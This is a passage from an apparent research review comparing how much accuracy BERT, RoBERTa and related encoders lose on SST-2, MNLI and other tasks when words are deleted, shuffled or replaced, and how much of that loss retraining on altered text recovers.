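Random word order lowered SST-2 accuracy by only 8 points, so RoBERTa lost less accuracy when word order was missing than when the text kept all its information but used the wrong tokens. Wu and colleagues also replaced the whole embedding table with random numbers, and SST-2 accuracy was again 79%. On this task, pre-trained vectors assigned to the wrong tokens apparently helped no more than random ones.

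Sentiment classification was among the least affected tasks. On MNLI, RoBERTa did no better than guessing among the three labels. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can directly teach a model that a certain token tends to occur in favourable reviews, whereas comparing two sentences, as MNLI requires, depends on relationships between many different tokens, for which labelled examples provide much less direct evidence. Small accuracy losses on SST-2 and IMDb are therefore a poor guide to how well an encoder would handle altered text in other tasks.

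Further pre-training recovered 38 of the 54 points lost on MNLI but only 4 of the 15 lost on SST-2. Across all nine tasks, it recovered slightly more than half of the mean loss. It used fifteen million tokens, a tiny amount compared with RoBERTa's original pre-training, so the remaining loss may not be permanent.

An earlier experiment with BERT suggests that more thorough fine-tuning can also reduce the drop in performance. *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (Wu, Liu and Potts, 2021) replaced each word in a dataset one-to-one with another word from the same dataset, in both the training and test texts. On a version of the Stanford sentiment data with a third, neutral label, BERT's macro-F1 (averaged over the three labels) fell from 0.71 to 0.64. On QNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 79%, whereas RoBERTa's fell from 93% to 54% in the word-swap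 condition of *Oolong*.

The experiments differ in training as well as in models. Wu, Liu and Potts tried seven learning rates, up to 0.0008, and trained until the results stopped improving. The *Oolong* experiments used only two low rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004, and three passes over most datasets. If these settings explain much of the difference in results, the effect of pre-training mismatch depends partly on learning rate and training length, and the 13 points implied by Harel and colleagues' figures could shrink with other settings.

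Wu, Liu and Potts found that pre-trained BERT did better on the scrambled classification tasks than randomly initialized BERT, so the layers above the embedding table must contain knowledge that doesn't depend on which token has which vector. When they froze those layers and trained only the output layer, accuracy dropped sharply.

Developers face a similar problem when they give a model a new vocabulary, for example to adapt it to another language. *Language Adaptation on a Tight Academic Compute Budget* (2024) compared ways of filling the new embedding table. One was to copy the old rows unchanged, which in effect assigns them to new tokens at random. FOCUS, which maps new tokens to the old embedding space, gave the best results before any further training, and continued pre-training narrowed the differences. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025)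 tries to avoid this training by calculating vectors for the new tokens.

### Removing input and retraining

Comparing a retrained model with one that hasn't been retrained is an established method in research on explaining image classifiers. Researchers used to test an explanation by deleting the pixels it marked as important and measuring how far accuracy dropped. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy could drop either because the pixels were informative or because the classifier had never seen images with missing pixels. Their solution, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels from the training images too and trains a new model.

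They showed why this matters by overwriting a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant colour. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an accuracy of 76.68% on the original photographs. On the altered ones, it scored 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with retraining. In the notation used above, the total loss of 76.2 points consists of 13.2 for *C* − *B* and 63 for *B* − *T*. Train-test mismatch (*B* − *T*) therefore accounts for 83% of the loss, a larger share than in any of Harel and colleagues' results.

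Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only four of each example's 16 features carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model soon lost accuracy, even though the removed features carried no information about the label. With retraining, it lost none until they began removing the informative features.

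A similar effect occurs in text when the wording stays the same and only the tokenization changes. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) split each of the 1,000 most frequent English words in 50 unusual ways and compared the vectors that Llama-1b, a small generative model, computes for the usual and unusual splits. Fine-tuning on randomly varied splits brought the vectors closer together, especially in the deeper layers, while fine-tuning on the usual splits alone left them as far apart as before. Since the text itself is unchanged, information loss can't explain the model's sensitivity.

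Remove-and-retrain isolates information loss less well for RoBERTa than for ResNet-50. Hooker and colleagues trained every image model from random initial values, so the altered images could not conflict with pre-training, and *C* − *B* came closer to measuring information loss alone. A fine-tuned encoder starts with token meanings learned in pre-training, which can conflict with the altered texts. RoBERTa's 78% with rare representatives therefore underestimates the information left in SST-2, since the same information supports 91% with frequent ones.

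Accuracy after retraining can also be too high. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that the positions of deleted pixels may reveal the label, so that a retrained model learns to predict the label from them. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), who applied remove-and-retrain to RoBERTa in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give an example from sentiment classification. If a procedure hides "bad" only in unfavourable reviews, any "bad" still visible indicates a favourable one. Merging doesn't have this problem, because Harel and colleagues' rules don't use the labels.

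The amount removed also does not determine how much information is lost. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. When the deleted pixels are scattered, neighbouring pixels that look similar remain. Merged tokens are also scattered through a text, among words that help to identify them, which may be one reason why altering so many of them removes so little information.

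### Whether the retrained model is the right comparison

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raise a more basic objection to this reasoning. They argue that when a single trained model's prediction changes, the reason is unambiguous, because part of the input was replaced and that model responds to the new input in that way. Asking what it would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about another model, trained on different data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the original one, and Madsen and colleagues accept that their method evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

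The objection applies to *B* − *T* as well. Harel and colleagues' scores of 75% and 85% on SST-2 come from two different classifiers, so the 10-point difference isn't a property of either. A company that has deployed the classifier scoring 75% can't use the difference to tell which of the classifier's errors come from unfamiliar input and which from missing evidence.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless think unfamiliar input is a problem, for another reason. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then gives it the mask token. The training examples didn't cover that input, so the prediction depends largely on the model's initial weights and training settings, including the random seed. The same may be true of a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews and then given "his buffers University". Test-only accuracy could then vary more between training runs than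 train-and-test accuracy does, so a single published figure for *T* would be an uncertain estimate of how another fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa would do.

One classifier labels 85% of the merged SST-2 sentences correctly, so the sentences must contain enough evidence for at least that accuracy. Missing evidence therefore can't explain why the classifier fine-tuned on ordinary text scores 10 points lower. This reasoning holds even though the two classifiers are different.

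## Removing word classes from the training texts, the test texts or both

Harel and colleagues altered either the test texts alone or both the fine-tuning and test texts. Two studies of word deletion also altered the fine-tuning texts alone. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) labelled every word in MNLI with its part of speech and then deleted all the words of one class at a time: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners, conjunctions or numerals. For each class, they tried deleting the words from BERT's fine-tuning texts only (train-only deletion), its test texts only (test-only) and both (train-and-test).

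In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) applied the method to RoBERTa-base on eight GLUE tasks. They removed each of eight word classes from the training texts, the test texts or both, which made 192 set-ups. Removing the nouns from the SST-2 sentence "An unclassifiably awful study in self - and audience-abuse" leaves "an unclassifiably awful in - and".

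The table shows how many points RoBERTa lost. Two of the tasks are new here. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same, and in RTE, it judges whether a statement follows from a text. The STS-B and CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies.

| Task | Ordinary text | Nouns, train only | Nouns, test only | Nouns, both | Verbs, train only | Verbs, test only | Verbs, both |
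|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.61 | −0.57 | −7.34 | −5.85 | −0.92 | −5.28 | −5.05 |
| QNLI | 92.64 | −3.51 | −21.62 | −10.62 | −0.64 | −5.24 | −2.49 |
| QQP | 91.32 | −4.63 | −18.75 | −7.16 | −1.84 | −5.31 | −2.27 |
| MNLI | 87.89 | −2.24 | −15.04 | −10.42 | −0.94 | −10.28 | −7.57 |
| MRPC | 88.73 | −2.45 | −6.37 | −8.58 | −3.19 | −3.19 | −3.68 |
| RTE | 70.04 | −22.74 | −16.25 | −22.74 | −4.69 | −4.33 | −4.69 |
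| STS-B | 90.08 | −8.41 | −33.96 | −26.56 | −2.46 | −4.54 | −3.86 |
| CoLA | 64.05 | −24.34 | −46.30 | −29.73 | −40.79 | −59.75 | −43.83 |

### How much training on deleted text recovers

RoBERTa lost 7.3 points on SST-2 when nouns were deleted only at test time. Fine-tuning it on sentences without nouns recovered only 1.5 of those points, or 13 of the 872 development sentences, which is few enough to be chance. When verbs were deleted instead, fine-tuning on sentences without them recovered two sentences. Fine-tuning without nouns recovered a larger share of the test-only loss on other tasks: 31% on MNLI, 51% on QNLI and 62% on QQP.

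The SST-2 result also differs from Harel and colleagues' result for random pairs, where altering the training texts too recovered about half of the loss. This is probably because deletion, unlike merging, leaves the remaining words with their usual meanings. "Awful" still suggests a negative review when the nouns are removed, so a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary text has little to relearn, and most of the loss comes from missing evidence.

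QNLI and QQP require comparing two texts, and RoBERTa partly does this by matching words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found 15 attention heads (separate attention operations; RoBERTa-base has 144) that link similar words in a QNLI question and its answer. When they switched these heads off, the classifier's accuracy on examples it had previously got right fell to 76%, compared with 97% when they switched off 15 random heads. Nouns probably provide many of the matches. A classifier trained without them can learn to compare the verbs and adjectives instead, which would explain why training on text with words removed helps so much more on QNLI and QQP than on SST-2.

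### When only the training texts change

Removing the nouns from only the training texts made RoBERTa classify five fewer SST-2 sentences correctly. The training and test texts differed just as much as under test-only deletion, so a mismatch between them doesn't always cause a large drop in accuracy. The test texts here were complete English sentences, like those in RoBERTa's pre-training data, and they still contained the adjectives and verbs that it had learned to use in fine-tuning.

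Classifiers can also lose little performance when the words in their training texts are shuffled or masked. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base only on SST-2 sentences with shuffled words. It classified 91.97% of ordinary sentences correctly, compared with 94.04% after normal fine-tuning. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025), masking half the tokens during training lowered a multilingual BERT's F1 score on one task from 0.969 to 0.965.

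Talman and colleagues trained BERT on the original MNLI training texts plus eight copies, each missing a different word class, and its accuracy on ordinary text rose from 83.74% to 84.09%. The combined set is about nine times as large as the original, so the additional training might explain this small gain.

Deleting words only from the training texts hurts performance when those words decide the label. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) tested BERT with punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") removed from the training texts, the test texts, both or neither. One of their datasets, TREC-6, sorts short questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number.

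| Dataset | Neither altered | Train only | Test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.94% | 86.82% | 81.79% | 84.11% |
| TREC-6 | 96.88% | 55.20% | 48.80% | 85.64% |

The average TREC-6 question shrank from ten tokens to two. Standard stop word lists include "who", "where" and "how", which are the best clues to the kind of answer. BERT presumably learned to rely on the remaining topic words, which worked badly on complete questions. It still reached 86% accuracy when the training and test questions were both shortened, so most of the loss in the other two conditions came from the mismatch between the two sets.

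BERT lost nine points when stop words were removed from the SST-2 test texts, more than RoBERTa lost without nouns. Stop word lists usually include "not", which can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. BERT was also trained on only about a tenth as many examples as the GLUE version of SST-2 provides.

Talman and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-large on ANLI, which is similar to MNLI but harder. People wrote its examples in three rounds, trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Random guessing gets about a third of them right.

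| ANLI round | Ordinary text | Nouns deleted, train only | Nouns deleted, test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 57.6% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 41.0% | 32.4% |

Train-only deletion again caused the smaller loss of the two, but accuracy still fell by 16 points in the first round, compared with three for BERT on MNLI. So the tiny train-only loss on SST-2 partly reflects how easy that task is.

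### The exceptions, MRPC and RTE

RoBERTa did worse on MRPC and RTE when nouns were deleted from both the training and test texts than when they were deleted only from the test texts. On RTE, the cause is almost certainly a failed training run. Pham and colleagues count 131 "not entailment" labels among the 277 development pairs, so a classifier that always gave this answer would score 47.29%. RoBERTa scored exactly that in both conditions with noun-less training texts. Always giving the opposite answer would score 52.71%, and RoBERTa's score with nouns deleted only from the test texts, 53.79%, is just three pairs better. All three scores are at chance level, so we can't conclude anything about deletion from their order.

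RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MRPC about 3,700, compared with 67,000 for SST-2. With Talman and colleagues' settings, fine-tuning updated RoBERTa's weights about 230 times on RTE and 6,300 times on SST-2. The 230 updates were enough for RoBERTa to reach 70% accuracy on ordinary RTE text, but apparently not enough for it to learn the task from text without nouns.

On MRPC, RoBERTa scored 80.15% with nouns removed from both the training and test texts. This is well above the 68.4% it would get by always choosing the more common label, so near-chance performance doesn't explain the result. However, the score is only nine of 408 pairs lower than when nouns were removed from the test texts alone, and each score has a standard error of about two points. Small training sets also make results vary more between runs. Such variation seems a better explanation for the drop than any real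 harm from matching the training texts to the test texts. A small training set doesn't always prevent recovery, since RoBERTa regained 17 points on CoLA and 7 on STS-B, which have fewer than 10,000 training examples each.

### Which words carry the evidence

The number of deleted words does not predict the loss of accuracy well. By the token counts in the 2021 study, nouns make up about 25% of the MNLI test texts and adverbs about 5%. Yet BERT's accuracy fell by 13.9 points without nouns and by 11.3 without adverbs, so removing an adverb lowered accuracy about four times as much as removing a noun, on average. Determiners are twice as common as adverbs, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points. Part-of-speech taggers usually count "not" as an adverb, and Talman and colleagues note that negation in MNLI often indicates a contradiction. Harel and colleagues found a close relationship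 between accuracy and the share of the text left unchanged, which may therefore not hold for rules that select particular kinds of words.

On SST-2, deleting adjectives from both the training and test texts lowered RoBERTa's score the most, by 7.1 points, compared with 5.9 for nouns, 5.1 for verbs and 4.5 for adverbs. Deleting any of the other four classes lowered it by less than one point. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019), which tested older classifiers, suggests that adjectives, nouns and verbs provide overlapping evidence of sentiment. Its classifiers labelled 73% to 78% of reviews correctly from adjectives alone, 70% to 76% from nouns alone and 63% to 67% from verbs alone. Such overlap would limit the effect of deleting any one class.

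To see what sentiment words were left in the SST-2 sentences without nouns, Talman and colleagues ran them through NRCLex, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. RoBERTa had classified 761 of the sentences correctly, and NRCLex found the right sentiment in 383 (50%) of those. After they deleted the adjectives too, RoBERTa still classified 672 correctly (77% of the development set), but NRCLex found the right sentiment in only 125 of those.

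This analysis shows that clear sentiment words often remain, but not that RoBERTa relied on them. To show that, we would also need to know how often NRCLex found the right sentiment in the sentences that RoBERTa got wrong. NRCLex is also crude. It labelled "an unclassifiably awful in - and" as positive, so probably more than 383 sentences still had a clear sentiment word.

RoBERTa might also infer the missing words, since it was pre-trained to predict masked tokens. Talman and colleagues tested this on MRPC by replacing the first noun or verb in each sentence with a mask token.

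| Hidden word | Correct guesses, rest of sentence intact | Correct guesses, all other words of that class deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 34.1% | 14.7% |
| Verb | 66.4% | 31.1% |

RoBERTa could still guess some missing words from the damaged sentences, which may explain part of its accuracy. But a mask token marked where a word was missing, and plain deletion leaves no marker. The sentences also came from news, and a missing "masterpiece" in a film review may be harder to predict than a missing "said".

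### Sentences in the wrong order

Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words but breaks its grammar. Pham and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in SST-2 sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) had classified correctly. On average, the three models still gave the right label for 84% of the sentences, and for 91% when the shuffling kept groups of three neighbouring words together.

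Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar damaged SST-2 sentences in several ways and counted how often RoBERTa kept its original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Guessing would match the original prediction 50% of the time. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 84.8% of shuffled sentences and 83.3% of sentences with the words in alphabetical order. They also estimated how much each token contributed to the prediction and removed the less important half, and RoBERTa kept its prediction for 82.5% of those sentences.

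Pham and colleagues then used LIME, a method that hides words and records how the output changes, to find the most important word for RoBERTa's prediction on each of 523 sentences. RoBERTa had classified these sentences correctly in all five random orders. Of the 523 words, 300 were in a list of positive and negative terms. All 174 sentences with a positive top word were favourable, and 119 of the 126 with a negative one were unfavourable.

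They concluded that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. But the 293 matches make up only 34% of the development set, so the higher figure depends on assumptions about the other sentences. LIME also picked each word by its effect on a RoBERTa prediction that was already correct, so someone choosing the most telling word without RoBERTa would probably do worse.

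RoBERTa could in principle cope with shuffled sentences by working out the original order. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested this idea with a model trained to unscramble sentences. For a sentence *s* and a shuffled version *t*, they computed

pmi(*s*; *t*) = log<sub>2</sub> [*q*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)]

where *q*(*s* | *t*) is the probability that the unscrambling model gives to the original sentence, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that sentence according to an ordinary language model. A low value means that the original order is hard to recover. On COPA and BoolQ, which test reasoning about causes and reading comprehension, RoBERTa changed its answer much more often when the value was low. On SST-2, the value made almost no difference. RoBERTa apparently didn't need to recover the order there, because the words themselves were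 usually sufficient.

The same kind of model can depend heavily on word order in pre-training, where it predicts hidden words, and much less in sentiment classification. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that full shuffling reduced two multilingual encoders' accuracy at predicting hidden words almost to zero.

### Is it a mistake to rely on single words?

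All three groups see high accuracy on broken sentences as a sign that the models don't really understand language. Talman and colleagues conclude that most GLUE tasks don't require understanding the meaning of a sentence. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar go further and argue that a damaged sentence has no correct label, so a reliable model should choose at random. As evidence, they report that human raters found 94% of shuffled sentences incomprehensible, and that people's accuracy on an MNLI-style task fell from 77% to 35% when the text was damaged.

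But they did not ask anyone to judge the sentiment of damaged film reviews. Few readers would need grammar to recognize one of Pham and colleagues' shuffled sentences, "'s thrilling film are performances the", as praise. Readers can sometimes tell whether a reviewer liked a film even when they can't understand the sentence as a whole.

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should use such a word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, because negation or sarcasm can reverse the word's meaning. They accept that using "amazing" as a clue is sensible if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately.

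Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that some of these correlations are much more trustworthy than others. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He also shows that a sentiment word is unlikely to be uninformative. Suppose 90% of favourable reviews say the food "is great" and 10% say it "isn't bad", while 90% of unfavourable ones say it "is bad" and 10% say it "isn't great". A review containing "great" is then favourable 90% of the time. "Great" would be uninformative only if negated phrases were as common as plain ones.

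Eisenstein's argument seems right for SST-2, where the task is to identify the reviewer's verdict and reviewers mostly state it with words like "thrilling" and "awful". If so, the deletion and shuffling results are mainly evidence about the dataset. They don't distinguish a classifier that relies on "thrilling" from one that relies on "Spielberg", which *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives as an example of a misleading clue in film reviews.

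RoBERTa also uses word order when it classifies intact sentences. In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) shuffled the words in both the training and test texts of SST-2, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 85.5%. A simpler classifier that averages word vectors scored 80.0%. This suggests that separate words are enough to classify a large majority of SST-2 sentences, but that RoBERTa needs word order for about one in ten. Those sentences presumably contain negation or contrast, which a classifier relying on single words would misread.

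### Longer texts and repeated verdicts

Reviews that express their verdict several times should be easier to classify after some words are lost. If each sentiment word independently has a 50% chance of disappearing, half of the texts with one such word will have none left, compared with only one in 1,024 of those with ten. This fits RoBERTa's smaller loss on IMDb than on SST-2 when Harel and colleagues used random pairs in both the training and test texts.

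Hessel and Schofield shuffled the words in the training and test texts of several datasets of different lengths to find out whether archives could release word counts instead of private or copyrighted texts.

| Task | Average length | BERT, ordinary → shuffled | RoBERTa, ordinary → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 19 words | 92.6 → 86.7 | 95.8 → 85.5 |
| Offensive social media posts | 23 tokens | 84.1 → 83.4 | 84.8 → 82.9 |
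| Controversial Reddit posts | 111 tokens | 65.2 → 64.1 | 66.5 → 62.9 |
| Type of medical transcript | 578 tokens | 30.1 → 34.3 | 31.5 → 34.9 |

Both models improved on the longest texts. But length can't be the only cause of the differences between datasets, because the offensive posts are almost as short as SST-2 sentences and performance dropped much less on them. The task may also matter, since the topic of a medical transcript is probably easier to recognise from separate words than a reviewer's opinion.

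IMDb lost its advantage over SST-2 when random pairs altered only the test texts. A longer review keeps more of its sentiment words, but it also contains more replacement words, which can mislead a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary text. Deletion adds no such words, so accuracy should fall less on IMDb than on SST-2 even when only the test texts are changed, but Talman and colleagues did not include IMDb in either study. Deleting a whole word class is also harsher than deleting words at random, because if a review calls a film "dull" ten times, deleting adjectives removes all ten. The sentiment would then remain only if words of another class also expressed it, such as the verb "bored" or the noun "failure".

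## How the choice of replacement changes the loss

Deleting a token only removes evidence from a text, while replacing it with an unrelated token can also add false evidence. To measure how much this matters, an experiment has to alter the same share of tokens each time and vary only what replaces them. Hase and colleagues ran such an experiment while looking for the best way to hide words when explaining a classifier's decisions.

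### Five ways to remove a token

They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset for the same task as MNLI. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten classifiers with different random seeds on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in each validation text in five ways.

| Method | What the classifier receives when "dull" is missing from "a dull film" |
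|---|---|
| Blocked attention | "a" in first position and "film" in third, with the second position switched off |
| Mask token | "a", the mask token, "film" |
| Deletion | "a film", with "film" now in second position |
| Zero vector | "a", a row of zeros instead of a token's vector, "film" |
| Averaging over plausible words | several complete versions, such as "a short film" and "a great film", whose predictions the program averages |

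Blocked attention changes the attention weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> directly. If *m*<sub>j</sub> is 0 for a removed token and 1 for any other, the new weights are

*a*′<sub>ij</sub> = *m*<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *m*<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>ik</sub>

so the remaining tokens share all the weight and nothing flows from the removed ones.

Blocked attention and the mask token gave the highest accuracies. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.4 for BERT on SST-2, 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI and 4.7 for RoBERTa on SST-2. All four gaps are statistically significant.

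With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion gave up to 4.72 points lower accuracy than blocked attention. Both methods leave the classifier with the same words in the same order. The only difference is that deletion renumbers the positions of the remaining words to close the gaps.

For BERT on SST-2, replacing tokens with the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than replacing them with the mask token. Neither replacement carries any information about the missing word. The difference probably arises because BERT processed many mask tokens in pre-training but never a zero vector.

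Averaging over plausible words did worst. It was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, although it is the only one of the five that gives the classifier complete texts made of ordinary words.

### Why plausible words might mislead

In theory, averaging should work very well. If *v* is the visible part of a text and *w* stands for the missing words, the probability of label *y* is

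*p*(*y* | *v*) = Σ<sub>w</sub> *p*(*w* | *v*) *p*(*y* | *v*, *w*)

If the language model used for the first factor and the classifier used for the second were both perfect, no method could predict the label better from the visible words. Hase and colleagues approximated the sum with ten sets of replacement words drawn from BERT, or from RoBERTa when the classifier was RoBERTa. In a trial on SNLI, ten sets did slightly better than 25, 50 or 100.

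Some of the 10-point gap comes from the scoring. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues made ten random choices of tokens to remove from each text and took a majority vote of the ten predictions. The averaging method was too slow for this, so they made only one choice per text. If a classifier labels a review correctly for 70% of the possible choices, it has a 70% chance of being right with one choice, but about a 90% chance with a vote over ten independent choices, counting ties as half. The ten versions together also contain more of the text. Even when each version lacks 80% of the tokens, any given token has an 89% chance of appearing in at least one. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 10 points, but nobody has measured by how much.

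If a gap remains, false evidence is a plausible cause. A language model given only "a" and "film" may well suggest "great" where the reviewer wrote "dull", since both words fit. Unlike a mask token, "great" expresses an opinion, and the classifier's input doesn't show that the word was a guess. Averaging cancels such errors only if the language model gives both words the right probabilities and the classifier is not overconfident about either. This explanation is conjecture, since Hase and colleagues didn't test it.

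Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared deleting one token at a time from the input of BERT classifiers with replacing that token with words that BERT suggested.

| Dataset | Loss when one token is deleted | Loss when BERT replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 3.52 | 2.20 |
| e-SNLI (SNLI with written explanations) | 4.92 | 4.86 |
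| MultiRC (reading comprehension, about 300 tokens) | 1.10 | 0.24 |

Replacing words with plausible ones did slightly less harm than deleting them here. But BERT's first suggestion was the original word about 49% of the time on SST, so many replacements restored the original text. If half of them did, and those caused no loss, the others caused a loss of about 4.4 points each, which is more than deletion caused. That comparison is also unfair, because the words BERT fails to predict are probably more informative, so single-token tests don't show which method does more harm.

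Pham and colleagues also deleted about half the tokens on average, which lowered BERT's accuracy on SST from 87.8% to 71.5%. BERT kept 57% of its lead over guessing. RoBERTa kept 56% on SST-2 when Harel and colleagues merged random pairs in the test texts, which changed about half the tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and test sets differ, but it doesn't suggest that unrelated words do much more harm than gaps in short texts.

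When Pham and colleagues altered the training texts as well, it made almost no difference whether they deleted tokens or replaced them with plausible words. With 10% of SST-2 tokens altered at random, retrained classifiers averaged 89.2% after deletion and 89.4% after replacement. The averages were 87.8% and 88.2% with 20% altered, and 85.6% and 85.2% with 30%. The two kinds of text apparently contain about the same amount of usable evidence. Hase and colleagues likewise found that most differences between their other four methods disappeared once BERT had trained on texts with tokens removed. The gaps between methods therefore seem to come mainly from unfamiliar input, and much less from what each method removes.

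### Random noise and similar tokens

Harel and colleagues tested two further rules for finding a replacement close in meaning to the original token. Both use the embedding table, where tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors.

The first rule comes from Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*. It adds a random vector *N* to a token's embedding and replaces the token with whichever one is nearest to the result. The probability density of *N* is proportional to

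exp(−*η*‖*N*‖)

where ‖*N*‖ is the length of the vector and *η* sets the amount of noise. A larger *η* means less noise. In practice, a program draws a random direction and then a length from a gamma distribution, whose mean is the number of dimensions divided by *η*. BERT-base has 768 dimensions.

| *η* | Average length of the noise | SST tokens left unchanged (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 | 1.5% |
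| 75 | 10.2 | 10.8% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 34.0% |
| 125 | 6.1 | 63.5% |
| 150 | 5.1 | 85.0% |
| 175 | 4.4 | 95.1% |

Noise of length 5 leaves most tokens unchanged, even though Qu and colleagues found that BERT's token vectors are on average less than 2 apart. In 768 dimensions, only a small part of a random step leads towards any one other token. That part is typically the step's length divided by √768, or about 0.18 when *η* is 150. A token 2 units away becomes nearer than the original only if that part exceeds 1, more than five times its typical size. When *η* is 100, the typical part is 0.28, and the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 1 in 6,500 for each such token. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so a few of them will usually end up nearer than the original.

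Some tokens are replaced by dissimilar ones. With *η* at 150, for example, "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" became "the caleb are kill and will strike circle nerve".

In Harel and colleagues' own example, which used the same setting with RoBERTa's embeddings, "no apparent joy" became "non evident joyful". All three tokens changed, each to one close in form or meaning. If 85% of tokens stayed unchanged, as with BERT, all three would change in only about one three-token phrase in 300. Harel and colleagues may have excluded the original token from the search, or RoBERTa's vectors may be spaced differently. They don't report an unchanged share for this rule, so their noise results can't be placed on the same scale as those for merging.

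### STENCIL

The second rule, which Harel and colleagues devised themselves, is called STENCIL. It makes each replacement depend on the surrounding words. For the token *t*<sub>k</sub> at position *k*, it computes a weighted average of the embeddings in a window around that position and picks the nearest token in the vocabulary:

*t*′<sub>k</sub> = argmin<sub>t</sub> ‖ *E*[*t*] − Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> *E*[*t*<sub>i</sub>] ‖

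Here *E*[*t*] is the embedding of token *t*, *i* runs from *k* − *n*/2 to *k* + *n*/2, and the weights *f*<sub>i</sub> add up to one. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ centred on position *k*. With a window of nine tokens and σ = 0.8, the token itself gets 50% of the weight, each adjacent token 23%, each token two places away 2%, and those further out almost nothing. The rule never returns the original token, so it alters the whole text.

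A variant called punctuated STENCIL sets the weight of the token itself to zero, so the replacement depends only on its neighbours.

Take the phrase "a dull film" and suppose that each embedding has just two numbers. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average at the position of "dull" is

0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (8, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 8) = (4, 2)

The punctuated variant gives "a" and "film" half the weight each, so its average is (0, 4).

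| Token | Embedding | Distance from (4, 2), STENCIL | Distance from (0, 4), punctuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| dull | (8, 0) | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| film | (0, 8) | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| boring | (6, 1) | **2.2** | 6.7 |
| movie | (1, 7) | 5.8 | **3.2** |
| great | (−6, 1) | 10.0 | 6.7 |

STENCIL replaces "dull" with "boring", which keeps the negative sentiment. The punctuated variant replaces "dull" with "movie", but it also replaces "film" with "dull", because "dull" is now the only neighbour of "film" within this three-token window. The sentiment word therefore moves one place along and isn't lost. Something similar happened in Harel and colleagues' example, where punctuated STENCIL turned "no apparent joy" into "apparent No joyful".

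Random noise can also move the vector for "dull" closer to "boring" than to its original position. For example, adding the noise vector (−1, 2) moves it to (7, 2), which is 1.4 from "boring" and 2.2 from "dull".

### Results for similar tokens

Harel and colleagues tested both rules with RoBERTa on SST-2 and IMDb. For QNLI they used T5-small, which has an encoder but generates its answer as text. They used a window of nine tokens, with σ = 0.8 for STENCIL and σ = 1.0 for the punctuated variant.

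| Dataset and model | Rule | Test-only accuracy | Train-and-test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Ordinary text | 94.5% | 94.5% | – |
| | Noise, *η* = 100 | 80.0% | 87.8% | 7.8 |
| | Noise, *η* = 150 | 83.0% | 90.0% | 7.0 |
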